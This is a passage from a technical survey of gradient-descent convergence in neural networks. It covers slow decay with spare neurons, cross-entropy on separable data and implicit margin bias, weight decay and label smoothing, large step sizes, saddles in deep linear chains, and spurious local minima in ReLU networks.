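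The theorem requires the starting weights to have a scale at most of order n^-4226, which for two students is about 10^-1272, far smaller than any positive number a computer ordinarily stores. This requirement looks like an artefact of the proof, since the loss still fell at close to t^-3 in experiments with a scale of 0.1, for every n ≥ 2 tested.

In this setting the output weight of every student neuron is fixed at 1, so a spare neuron cannot be turned off by shrinking that weight to zero. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) trains the output weights a_i as well, which restores the conserved imbalance a_i² − ‖w_i‖². The students start with the same direction and the same contribution to the output, and differ only in this imbalance. If one student has a large positive imbalance and the others an equally large negative one, the first turns quickly and learns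 the teacher neuron, while the contributions of the others shrink toward zero.

Exponential convergence can still occur with two students if, at the solution, the spare one has output weight zero and a direction different from the teacher's. Changing its output weight then changes the network's function to first order, while changing its direction has no effect. The Hessian is therefore zero only along the set of solutions, so the Morse–Bott property holds and nearby flows converge exponentially.

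### Spare components in mixture models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the data's density. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Over-Parameterized Score Matching for a Single Gaussian*, fit the score of a single Gaussian with a student model in the form of a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made of several bell-shaped components. The mixture has n components, and the student's parameters are their means.

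They prove that at high noise levels the loss after τ steps is at most of order 1/√τ. This bound is loose in at least the simplest case, where the true mean is 0 and a one-dimensional student has two means at m and −m. The loss is then close to m⁴ for small m, and it decays like 1/(16t²) under gradient flow.

At low noise levels, the outcome depends on the initialization. When the means are initialized randomly around a point far from the true mean, with high probability one of them converges to the true mean and the rest diverge to infinity. The loss is eventually at most 1/(ητ) up to a shift in τ, and it decays no faster than τ^(−1−ε) for any ε > 0. Shah and colleagues had proved linear convergence when the number of components is correct.

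The theorem requires a starting distance of at least 10^9·√d·n^10, but the effect appears at much smaller distances. In experiments with five means in three dimensions, all five converged from a distance of 4. From a distance of 6, only one converged, and the loss curve approached 1/τ.

*Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (2025) studies expectation-maximisation on a model in which each data point follows one of two linear relations, with coefficients β and −β, when the true β is zero. The algorithm alternates between estimating which relation produced each point and refitting β. Its estimate of β shrinks to zero exponentially if the assumed proportions of the two relations are unequal, but only like 1/√t if they are equal.

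With proportions π and 1 − π, the average prediction is (2π − 1)β·x, so the loss has a quadratic term in β. At π = ½ the predictions cancel on average, so the quadratic term vanishes and the loss starts with fourth powers, as for x⁴, where the distance to the minimum also shrinks like 1/√t.

Larger steps can also speed up convergence. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) alternates ordinary gradient descent with Polyak steps, which use the step size (f − f*)/‖∇f‖². On x⁴ a Polyak step moves x to ¾x, so the loss falls by the same factor each time. On ½x² + y⁴, using only Polyak steps could magnify any remaining error in x, because the steps are so long near the valley floor. A few gradient descent steps beforehand shrink that error. For a single-Gaussian teacher the combined method converges at a nearly linear rate, but it requires knowing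 f*.

### Why extra parameters help on finite data

Extra width makes exponential convergence easier to prove on a finite dataset, but on the population loss a single spare neuron can make convergence slower than exponential. The difference comes from the tangent kernel K = JJᵀ.

With n training outputs, PL holds where this n × n matrix is well conditioned. Each additional neuron adds columns to J and a positive semidefinite matrix to K, so it cannot lower λ_min(K). In a very wide network, the neurons' weight vectors start in many different directions and barely change, so together the neurons can correct any pattern of n errors.

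The population loss has infinitely many outputs, one for every possible input. A finite set of parameters cannot correct every pattern of errors on them, so K alone cannot give a positive constant. The constant depends on whether the parameters can correct the errors that remain near a solution. Once two students point along v, their derivatives are the same function of the input, equal to x where the teacher is active and zero elsewhere, so the spare neuron adds no new correction to first order. But it allows a new kind of error, on the thin wedge of inputs where only one of the two neurons is active, and the shared derivative barely overlaps with that error.

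Kernel arguments are also poorly suited to this problem because, as Safran and colleagues note, they cannot explain how gradient descent learns even one ReLU neuron unless the width is exponential in the input dimension.

When the student trains on a finite sample of N inputs, the slow decay eventually becomes exponential. For the symmetric pair, the wedge contains about 4Nε/π examples. Since ε ≈ π/(2t), this is about 2N/t, which falls to one at about t = 2N. After that, the two neurons are typically active on the same examples, so the network is linear on the data and any remaining error decays exponentially. For N = 1,000, the exponential phase would begin at t ≈ 2,000, when the loss is already about 2 × 10^-10.

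## Cross-entropy loss, whose minimum may lie at infinity

Gradient flow is slow near a flat minimum, but it still converges to a minimiser. Cross-entropy loss, which is usually used to train classifiers, may have no minimiser. For one training example, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

With two labels, the model can output a single score whose sign gives the predicted label. The margin m of an example is this score, with its sign flipped if the correct label is negative, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), which shrinks as m grows but is positive for every finite m.

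A linear classifier with weight vector w has margins m_i = ⟨w, z_i⟩, where z_i is the i-th input, multiplied by −1 if its label is negative. The data are linearly separable if some w makes every margin positive. Repeatedly doubling such a w doubles every margin each time and drives the loss toward 0, so the infimum is 0, but no finite w reaches it.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that there is no finite critical point either. The negative gradient is a sum of the z_i with positive coefficients, so its dot product with any separating vector is positive and the gradient is never zero. The local theorems don't apply here because they require a minimiser and the Hessian at that point. PL also fails globally for every μ > 0, since a PL function always attains its infimum.

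### One weight and one example

Take f(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)) and start the flow at w = 0. The equation dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w) has the exact solution

w + e^w = t + 1

For large t, w is therefore close to log t and the loss is close to 1/t.

| t | w | Loss | Second derivative | ½f'²/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-7 |

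The last column is the PL ratio. It falls in proportion to the loss, so no positive μ works along the path.

The same happens for every separable dataset. Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026) show in *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* that if the inputs have length at most 1 and f is the average loss, both ‖∇f‖ and the largest Hessian eigenvalue are at most f. The PL ratio is then at most f/2.

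A matching lower bound uses the margin γ of the dataset, the largest number for which some unit vector u has ⟨u, z_i⟩ ≥ γ for every i. Once the loss is below log 2 divided by the number of examples, every prediction is correct, and taking the dot product of −∇f with u gives

‖∇f‖ ≥ 0.72γf

This is the Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent 1, and it implies that the loss is at most about 2/(γ²t).

### The direction converges much more slowly than the loss

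Rescaling w does not change any prediction, so a linear classifier's accuracy depends only on the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small constant step satisfies

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

where t counts steps and ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the one that maximises the smallest margin for a given length of w. The remainder ρ(t) is bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows at most like log log t. As w grows, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and they pull w towards the direction that treats them best.

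Dividing by the length of w leaves an error in direction of order 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. For the exponential loss e^(−m), which is almost the same as the logistic loss at large margins, two examples z₁ = (2, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1) give a flow with a closed form. From the origin,

w₁ = ½log(1 + 4t),  w₂ = log(1 + t)

and ŵ = (½, 1), so the ratio w₁/w₂ should tend to 0.5. At t = 10^6 the summed loss is about 10^-6 but the ratio is still 0.550. At t = 10^12 it is 0.525. Halving the error in direction requires squaring the training time.

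Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, independently proved convergence to the same direction for every separable dataset, with a slower bound of √(log log t/log t). Soudry and colleagues also cover cross-entropy with many labels, where the weights again grow like log t for almost every dataset.

They use this slow drift to explain why validation loss can rise while validation error falls. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images had a training error of 0.07 per cent at epoch 400 and zero by epoch 2,000. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its validation error fell slightly, from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent, but its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The weights keep growing, which makes the model more confident in its remaining mistakes.

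### Deep networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, start from a moment when the loss is already low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, under gradient flow,

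loss ≈ 1/(t(log t)^(2−2/L)),  parameter norm ≈ (log t)^(1/L)

up to constant factors. For L = 1 these are the rates of the linear model.

The logarithm comes from the tangent kernel K. Take the two-weight network with output ab and loss f = e^(−ab), starting at a = b = 1. The weights stay equal, K = a² + b² = 2·log(1/f), and

df/dt = −Kf² = −2·log(1/f)·f²

At t = 1,000 the loss is about 6 × 10^-5, compared with 10^-3 for a linear model. K has grown from 2 to 19.5, but the PL ratio ½Kf has fallen from 0.37 to 0.0006. Under squared error, a kernel bounded below guarantees PL because the derivative of the loss with respect to the output has size √(2f). Under cross-entropy that derivative has size f, which is far smaller than √(2f) near zero loss, and K grows too slowly to compensate.

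Lyu and Li also show that a smoothed version of the normalised margin, the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^L for parameters θ, never decreases. Any limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximising this margin, but in a deep network it may not maximise the margin. Homogeneity alone does not guarantee that the direction converges, since Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction of the flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for standard homogeneous networks in 2020.

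Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and many activation functions break homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to networks whose deviation from homogeneity grows more slowly than their output. In ab + a, for example, the second term becomes negligible relative to the first as the weights grow. For the exponential loss, Cai, Zhou and colleagues prove that the direction of the weights converges and that the same rates hold with L replaced by M, the order of the dominant part. The flow must first reach a loss below a threshold that shrinks as the deviation grows.

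### Weight decay and label smoothing

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. For a linear model with inputs of length at most 1, the regularised loss is λ-strongly convex and (1 + λ)-smooth (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025, *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*). So it has one finite minimiser, and under gradient flow the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt).

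Label smoothing changes the target instead. The correct label gets probability 1 − α rather than 1, and with two labels the loss becomes

(1 − α)log(1 + e^(−m)) + α·log(1 + e^m)

Its minimum is at m = log((1 − α)/α), where the second derivative is α(1 − α). For the one-weight example, the two methods give:

| Loss | Minimiser | Second derivative there | Long-run decay of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
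| Logistic loss alone | none | none | 1/t |
| With weight decay, λ = 0.001 | w = 5.25 | 0.0062 | e^(−0.0124t) |
| With label smoothing, α = 0.05 | w = 2.94 | 0.0475 | e^(−0.095t) |

Gradient flow with weight decay converges faster here than the guaranteed e^(−0.002t) because the data add some curvature at the minimiser. The second derivative there is λ(1 + w − λw²), where w grows roughly like log(1/λ). In directions perpendicular to all the inputs, the curvature is exactly λ.

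With label smoothing, if a linear model can match every smoothed target exactly, its PL constant near the solutions is about α(1 − α) times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the average of z_i z_iᵀ. The minimum is finite even when no exact match exists, because the loss on each example now penalises margins that are too large as well as those that are too small. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that label smoothing also speeds up convergence in trained networks, and finds that it makes the loss better conditioned around the minimum in a simplified model that treats the last layer's inputs as free variables.

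Both methods change the optimization problem as well as the speed of convergence. With λ = 0.001, the logistic loss itself converges to 0.0053 instead of zero. A smaller λ lowers this limit but also slows the decay.

For deeper models the guarantee is only local. For example, adding (λ/2)(a² + b²) to e^(−ab), with 0 < λ < 1, creates minima at a = b = ±√log(1/λ). The Hessian eigenvalues at both minima are 2λ and 2λ·log(1/λ), so gradient flow that starts close enough to either one converges to it exponentially. But the origin is a saddle, so the regularized loss is not convex.

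### Larger steps

The limit 2/λ_max on the step size η is fixed at a finite minimum, but on separable data the curvature shrinks with the loss, so every constant step size eventually becomes stable. Once the loss is below 1/η, it never rises. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that even with step sizes far above the classical limit, the weights grow like log t and the direction error shrinks like 1/log t.

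Gradient descent with large steps can also reduce the loss faster than gradient flow. In the one-weight example, a single step of size 40 moves w from 0 to 20, where the loss is 2 × 10^-9. The flow needs t ≈ 485 million to reach the same point. With several examples, a large step can overshoot, and the loss may oscillate before it settles. A 2024 analysis showed that this unstable phase lasts at most a number of steps proportional to the step size η. If η is proportional to T, the loss after T steps is then of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

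Two papers from October 2026 shorten the unstable phase. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that gradient descent with step size η = 1/ε reaches loss ε in O((log(1/ε))^p) steps, where p depends on the margin and the rank of the data. The exponent can be large. For data of rank 3 with margin 0.1, p = 15, and the bound at ε = 10^-6 exceeds 10^17 steps.

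Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, show that the number of steps need not depend on ε, for any number of classes. With n examples, some fixed number of steps, at most 4n/γ² + 1, reaches every target loss if η is large enough. As η grows, the weights divided by η follow a version of the perceptron, a classical algorithm that repeatedly adds misclassified examples to its weights. The perceptron finds a separating vector in finitely many steps. Multiplying that vector by η makes every margin proportional to η, so the loss becomes exponentially small in η. In three or more dimensions, n and γ alone do not determine how large η must be.

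Weight decay makes the minimum finite again, and Wu and colleagues find that gradient descent generally diverges with step sizes above order 1/(λ·log(1/λ)). This matches the limit 2/λ_max, since the largest curvature at the minimiser is of order λ·log(1/λ). Below that limit, step sizes of order 1/√λ cut the number of steps from order 1/λ to order 1/√λ when λ is small compared with γ²/n². Nesterov's method achieves the same order.

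Scaling each step by the inverse of the loss gives an exponential rate without weight decay. In continuous time the equation becomes dw/ds = −∇f/f, which is gradient flow on log f. The lower bound on the gradient then gives

d(log f)/ds = −‖∇f‖²/f² ≤ −0.52γ²

so the loss decays exponentially in s. The path is the same as before, only faster, so the direction still lags far behind the loss. When Lyu and Li scaled the learning rate this way for a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the loss fell below 10^-800 within 9,000 epochs. The normalised margin reached about 1.2 × 10^-3, compared with 1.8 × 10^-4 at a constant learning rate.

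*Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines this scaling with a large base step η. After 1/γ² steps, the loss at the average of the iterates is at most e^(−γ²η/4), for any η. The paper also constructs datasets on which every first-order batch method needs on the order of 1/γ² steps just to separate the data. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses steps that compensate for the shrinking gradient, which improves the error in the direction from order 1/log t to order log t/√t.

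Kale and colleagues choose the growing step sizes in advance, using only the margin and the starting point, and the loss never rises. Under their schedule, the logarithm of the total step length eventually grows like the cube root of t, the number of steps. The loss therefore falls faster than any power of 1/t but more slowly than e^(−ct), although they call the convergence exponential.

### Data that no model can separate

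If no nonzero w gives every example a margin of at least zero, scaling up the weights eventually raises the loss. Ji and Telgarsky show that the loss is then strongly convex on every bounded region and has one finite minimiser, so the flow converges exponentially. Sontag's example log(1 + e^k) + log(1 + e^(−2k)) satisfies only the semiglobal form of PL. Its minimum is at k ≈ 0.42, where the second derivative is about 1.08, so the gap between the loss and its minimum eventually decays like e^(−2.16t). Large constant steps lose their advantage on such data because gradient descent can settle into a cycle instead of converging.

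Many datasets lie between the two cases. Ji and Telgarsky prove that every dataset splits uniquely into a separable part and a part whose examples conflict. The weights converge to a finite point in the directions that the conflicting examples span, and grow like log t in a perpendicular direction. Any separable part makes convergence slower than exponential.

A language model's training data contains conflicting examples whenever the same context has several continuations. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, assume that the input fully determines the next token, which is not true of ordinary text. If one word follows a context 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, the best prediction gives them those probabilities, and the loss cannot go below 0.61.

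This does not by itself restore exponential convergence. A token that never follows the context in the training data should get probability zero, which requires an infinitely negative score relative to the others. If the model can adjust each score freely, that token's probability, and with it the remaining gap in the loss, shrinks only like 1/t. Label smoothing removes the problem by giving every token a positive target probability. Long contexts also rarely repeat word for word, so a model large enough to memorise its training text could still push the training loss towards zero, even though it could not do so on new text.

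## Saddle points and poor local minima away from the solution

The local convergence rate applies only once the flow is near a minimiser. The PL inequality cannot hold globally if the loss has even one critical point with a value above f*. The function ½(ab − 1)² has such a point, a saddle at the origin, and the losses of ordinary networks have them too.

If all the weights of a feedforward network are zero and its output bias is the average target, the network predicts the average target for every input. This is rarely the best it can do, but the gradient of the squared error is zero. The last hidden layer gives the same values for every input and the errors sum to zero, so the errors cancel in the gradient of the output weights and bias. The gradient of every earlier parameter contains the output weights as a factor, so it is zero too.

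Making a network wider does not remove such points. At a critical point of a narrow network, replacing one hidden neuron with two copies, each with half the original output weight, leaves the outputs unchanged and the gradient at zero. A network wide enough to fit its data exactly therefore has a copy of every critical point of every narrower network that cannot fit the data.

Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, trained a three-layer LSTM, a recurrent network, on two text datasets and found that PL could hold along these runs only with a constant of about 10^-8 to 10^-7. Even with the larger value, PL guarantees only that the gap shrinks by a factor of e every 5 million units of time. Early in training, the downhill direction also pointed away from the weights the run eventually reached.

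### Depth and the time to leave a saddle

Consider a chain of N layers with one weight each and target 1, so that the loss is ½(w₁w₂⋯w_N − 1)². If all the weights start at the same small value δ, they stay equal, and their common value u follows

du/dt = u^(N−1)(1 − u^N)

While u is small, the last factor is close to 1. For N = 2, u then grows like δe^t and reaches order 1 after a time of about log(1/δ). For N > 2 the time is about

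(δ^(−(N−2)) − 1)/(N − 2)

| Layers N | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Escape time, δ = 0.01 | Escape time, δ = 0.001 | Long-run decay of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and −1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | e^(−4t) |
| 3 | all 0 | about 100 | about 1,000 | e^(−6t) |
| 4 | all 0 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 | e^(−8t) |
| 5 | all 0 | about 330,000 | about 330 million | e^(−10t) |

The escape time scales differently for two layers than for three or more because the lowest-order nonconstant term in the loss changes degree. The loss expands to f = ½ − p + ½p², where p is the product of the weights. For N = 2, the term −p is quadratic and gives the Hessian at the origin a negative eigenvalue, which sets the time scale for escape. For N > 2, this term has degree N, so the Hessian at the origin is zero and sets no time scale. The escape time then grows like a power of 1/δ instead of logarithmically.

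For N = 3 and δ = 0.01, the weights reach only 0.1 by t = 90, when the loss is still 0.499. By t = 100, the loss is below 0.04.

The last column of the table comes from the tangent kernel K, which equals N at the solution with all weights 1. If only the local rate mattered, the deepest chain would converge fastest. Close to the origin, K = N·u^(2N−2), which for three layers is 3 × 10^-8 at the start. A PL bound with that constant guarantees only that the loss halves by t ≈ 12 million.

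The three-weight chain has other saddles besides the origin. The gradient is zero wherever two of the weights are zero, so every point on the three coordinate axes is a critical point with loss ½. At (0, 0, c) the Hessian eigenvalues are c, −c and 0, and a flow that starts nearby escapes exponentially at rate |c|. Starting from (0.01, 0.01, 1) instead of (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) shortens the escape time from about 100 to about 5.

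Few trajectories end at the origin. The flow conserves w_i² − w_j² for every pair of weights, so a trajectory can reach the origin only if all the weights have the same absolute value. These starting points form lines, which have zero volume, like the stable manifold of an ordinary saddle. But trajectories on these lines approach the origin more slowly than they would approach an ordinary saddle. From (−0.01, −0.01, −0.01), the weights shrink like 1/(100 + t).

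### Exponential time in the depth

In practice, people start deep networks from random weights rather than setting every weight to 0.01. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies standard random starts for losses of the form f(w₁w₂⋯w_N). The main assumptions are that f is increasing on [−½, ∞) and that its infimum is lower than any value it takes there. Examples are (p + 1)² and log(1 + e^p), where the product p = w₁w₂⋯w_N has to become negative for the loss to approach its infimum. The choice of sign is arbitrary.

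Xavier initialisation draws the weights independently with mean zero and a variance that keeps the size of the outputs steady on average. With one weight per layer, the variance is 1. Shamir proves that, except with exponentially small probability, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in N to come within a fixed distance of the lowest loss. This holds even for step sizes that grow exponentially with N, up to some rate.

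This happens because a Gaussian weight with variance 1 has an average absolute value of only 0.80. With 50 layers, the product of the weights has an average absolute value of about 10^-5, and its typical absolute value is nearer 10^-14. The derivative with respect to each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is also tiny. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient stays tiny throughout a ball around the start.

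The second theorem covers weights that start close to 1. This initialization imitates residual connections, which turn a weight v near zero into 1 + v. The product is not small at first, but it must pass through zero to become negative. All the weights fall together, and when each reaches ¾, the product is only (¾)^N. If the weights are equal and the target is −1, gradient flow takes about 2^(N−2)/(N−2) units of time to bring them from 1 to ½. That is about 15,000 units for 20 layers and 6 × 10^12 for 50.

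Eventually one weight crosses zero, the others start growing again, and the method converges. For squared error, Shamir proves an upper bound on the number of steps that is also exponential in N, up to logarithmic factors. The bound requires the starting weights to have sufficiently different absolute values. If the absolute values are equal, no weight can cross zero before the others, and all the weights converge to the saddle at the origin.

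Residual connections do avoid the delay when the target has the same sign as the initial product. If the weights start at 1 and the target is 2, the weights only grow, so K never falls below N and the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2Nt). Shamir cites an earlier result that extends this to matrices. Starting from identity matrices, gradient descent converges in polynomial time if the target matrix is positive semidefinite, but never converges if the target is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue.

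Shamir's experiments used 25 × 25 matrices at depths from 2 to 8, with minus the identity as the target. The number of steps grew exponentially with depth when the matrices started from Xavier initialization or from the identity plus noise of variance 1/(25N)², but not when the noise had the larger variance 1/(25N). Unlike a single number, which has to pass through zero to change sign, a product of matrices can go around the zero matrix. Shamir also tried other objectives and found exponential growth uncommon.

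### Plateaus in deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions between them. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey what theorists know about gradient flow on these networks with squared error. They assume that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. Suitable coordinates reduce the loss to

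½‖Σ − W_h⋯W₁‖²

where the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries and Σ is a matrix with positive numbers σ_i on its diagonal, computed from the data. The survey assumes that these numbers are distinct.

Every gradient flow converges to a critical point, where the product of the weight matrices equals Σ with some, all or none of the σ_i replaced by zero. The loss there is half the sum of the squares of the replaced σ_i. With d outputs, there are 2^d ways to choose which σ_i to keep. Keeping all of them gives a minimum, and every other choice gives a saddle. The loss therefore has no poor local minima, but the PL condition fails near each of these saddles.

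No critical point is isolated. As in matrix factorisation, invertible changes to neighbouring weight matrices can leave the product unchanged, so each critical point lies in an unbounded family of others, and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at all of them. A saddle is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there. A saddle can be non-strict only if the product retains exactly the r largest σ_i for some r. Such a saddle is non-strict if, for example, three weight matrices have rank r and the others have rank at least r. The origin of a chain with three or more weights is a non-strict saddle of this kind, with r = 0.

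Gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point, but Wendin and Altafini note that it may not avoid non-strict ones, where the loss often stays flat for longer. Degenerate saddles of this kind also occur in nonlinear networks. In *Convergence of High-Index Saddle Dynamics for Degenerate Saddle Points on Critical Manifolds*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) extend the Morse–Bott property to saddles and prove linear convergence for a method that searches for saddles.

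When training starts near the origin, it moves from one saddle to the next and learns the largest σ_i first. Suppose a two-layer network has σ₁ = 4 and σ₂ = 1, with its layers aligned with the data and both components starting at 0.01 in each layer. Each component then follows du/dt = u(σ_i − u²). The loss starts at 8.5, drops to about 0.5 by t = 2, and is still 0.46 at t = 3. The second component halves its error at about t = 4.6. With three layers, the two components escape at t ≈ 25 and t ≈ 100, so the loss stays near 0.5 for about 75 units of time. When training starts far from the origin, it learns all the components at once, and faster.

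### Local minima in small ReLU networks

ReLU networks can have spurious local minima, which are local minima with a loss above the global minimum. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this for the student–teacher setting with Gaussian inputs and perpendicular teacher neurons. Their proof covers teachers with 6 to 20 neurons and students with the same number, along with some cases where the student has one more. In high dimensions, the result also holds for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights.

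The proof starts from a computer search. Gradient descent runs until the gradient almost vanishes at a point where the loss is clearly positive. Suppose that the gradient norm there is at most ε, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is λ > 0, and the third derivatives are at most B nearby. Moving a distance s from that point changes the loss by at least

−εs + ½λs² − (B/6)s³

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance s. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius s than at its centre, so the point in the ball where the loss is lowest lies strictly inside and is an exact local minimum. Safran and Shamir checked these bounds in symbolic arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

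The smallest example has six neurons and a loss of 0.025. Five student neurons each nearly match one teacher neuron. The sixth has a component of −0.60 along the remaining teacher neuron, so it points away from the neuron it should match, and the other five together compensate for it.

They then ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes, with up to 20 student neurons.

| Teacher neurons | Trapped, same number of students | Trapped, one extra student | Trapped, two extra students |
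|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

With 20 neurons in each network, 94 per cent of the runs ended in a spurious minimum. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue at these points was 0.038 on average, so they are nondegenerate and the local theorem applies to them. Gradient flow started near one of them converges to it exponentially, so exponential convergence of the loss is not evidence that the flow has reached the global minimum.

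Safran and colleagues later proved part of why extra neurons help. Splitting one student neuron w at a spurious minimum into two copies of ½w leaves the loss unchanged but turns the minimum into a saddle, provided the lengths of the neurons satisfy a condition that the team checked on minima found numerically.

This is because the copies can now move apart, to ½w + εu and ½w − εu with u perpendicular to w. By convexity of the ReLU, this can only raise the network's output, and only on the thin wedge of inputs where one copy is active and the other is not. The loss changes by order ε² times a weighted average of the errors on the wedge. If the student's output there is too low on average, the loss falls. At a global minimum there are no errors, so the loss changes only by order ε³.

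A larger network can still have spurious minima of its own, as the column for one extra student neuron shows. The extra neurons also slow the final approach to a global minimum.

### A condition that tolerates saddles

Islamov and colleagues propose a condition that permits saddles and local minima and still gives a convergence bound. Let f be the average of losses f_i, one for each training example, and let f_i* be the lowest value that f_i can take on its own. The α-β condition requires constants α > β > 0 such that every point x has a nearest minimiser x_p of f with

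⟨∇f_i(x), x − x_p⟩ ≥ α(f_i(x) − f_i(x_p)) − β(f_i(x) − f_i*)

for every i. Without the β term, the downhill direction of each f_i would have to lead towards x_p whenever f_i is higher at x than at x_p. The β term relaxes this.

Averaging over the examples gives a simpler inequality for the whole loss,

⟨∇f(x), x − x_p⟩ ≥ (α − β)(f(x) − f*) − βσ²

where σ² is f* minus the average of the f_i*. At a critical point the left side is zero, so the loss there exceeds f* by at most βσ²/(α − β). If the model can fit every example exactly, σ² is zero and the condition rules out non-global critical points, just as PL does. The two-weight network with target 1 therefore violates it at the origin. The condition tolerates saddles only when the examples conflict.

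For stochastic gradient descent with step size η ≤ (α − β)/(2L), Islamov and colleagues prove that the smallest expected gap in the first T steps is at most

D²/(η(α − β)T) + 2Lησ²/(α − β) + 2βσ²/(α − β)

where D is the initial distance to the minimisers and each f_i is L-smooth. The first two terms vanish with more steps and a smaller η. The last does not, and it is at least twice the gap at the highest saddle or local minimum in the region. The theorem thus cannot exclude a run that stays at such a point.

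In one of their own examples, the bound gives no information. The loss is the average of two wells, 1 − e^(−x²−y²) and the same function centred at (2, 2). The saddle at (1, 1) lies 0.36 above the minimum, so the bound's last term is at least 0.73, but the loss never exceeds its minimum by more than 0.5.

The experiments covered image classifiers, four larger workloads including a translation model, and language models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each training run was done twice with the same random seed. The first run gave the final weights, which stood in for x_p, and the second was used to test the inequality at every step. In every case, some pair (α, β) satisfied the inequality.

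However, the existence of a pair (α, β) that satisfies the condition is weak evidence. With f_i* set to zero, as in these tests, the right side of the condition equals (α − β)f_i(x) − αf_i(x_p). If every batch has a positive loss at the final weights, raising α and β by the same amount eventually satisfies the inequality along any finite run. The size of the smallest workable constants is more informative. These constants rose and then fell as the networks became wider, and they tended to fall with greater depth and larger batches. They were higher for the larger workloads, which Islamov and colleagues attribute to higher final losses. They also acknowledge that testing along a few trajectories leaves most of the loss landscape unexplored.

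### Critical points outside a set of zero volume

Wang shows that, under the conditions of the convergence theorem for transformers, K is nonsingular outside a certain set of zero volume, so every stationary point outside that set is a global minimiser of the squared-error loss. In the two-weight network, K is singular only at the saddle.

This result is consistent with the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found, because their loss averages over infinitely many inputs, so no finite layer is wide enough. The result also does not guarantee that gradient flow finds a global minimum. Wang points out that a trajectory can start outside the exceptional set and converge to a point inside it.

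A one-parameter model shows that this can happen from many starts. Let the output be x² − x³ and the target −1. K is zero only at x = 0 and x = 2/3, and the only other stationary point is the exact fit at x ≈ 1.47. But x = 0 is a local minimum with loss ½, and the flow converges to it from every start below 2/3, with the distance to 0 shrinking like e^(−2t). This model is not one of Wang's architectures, but it shows that the flow can converge to a zero-volume set of singular points from a large region of starts.

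Even where the flow reaches a global minimum, the theorem gives no uniform rate, because λ_min(K) can be arbitrarily small near the exceptional set. In the four-weight chain, K equals 4δ⁶ when all weights equal δ > 0. It is therefore nonsingular at these points, but it is only 4 × 10^-12 at δ = 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in δ makes the escape take a hundred times longer, so no single exponential bound with a fixed prefactor covers all starting points where K is nonsingular.

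## Measured Hessians of trained networks and the effect of finite steps

The local convergence rate describes only the end of a gradient flow run. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, uses large step sizes and estimates gradients from samples. Whether the local rate is observable depends on the spread of the trained network's Hessian eigenvalues and on how closely training follows gradient flow.

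### Estimating the eigenvalues of a matrix too large to store

The Hessian of a model with 150 million parameters has about 2 × 10^16 entries. Nobody can store it, but multiplying it by a vector v is cheap, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v:

Hv ≈ (∇f(x + εv) − ∇f(x − εv)) / (2ε)

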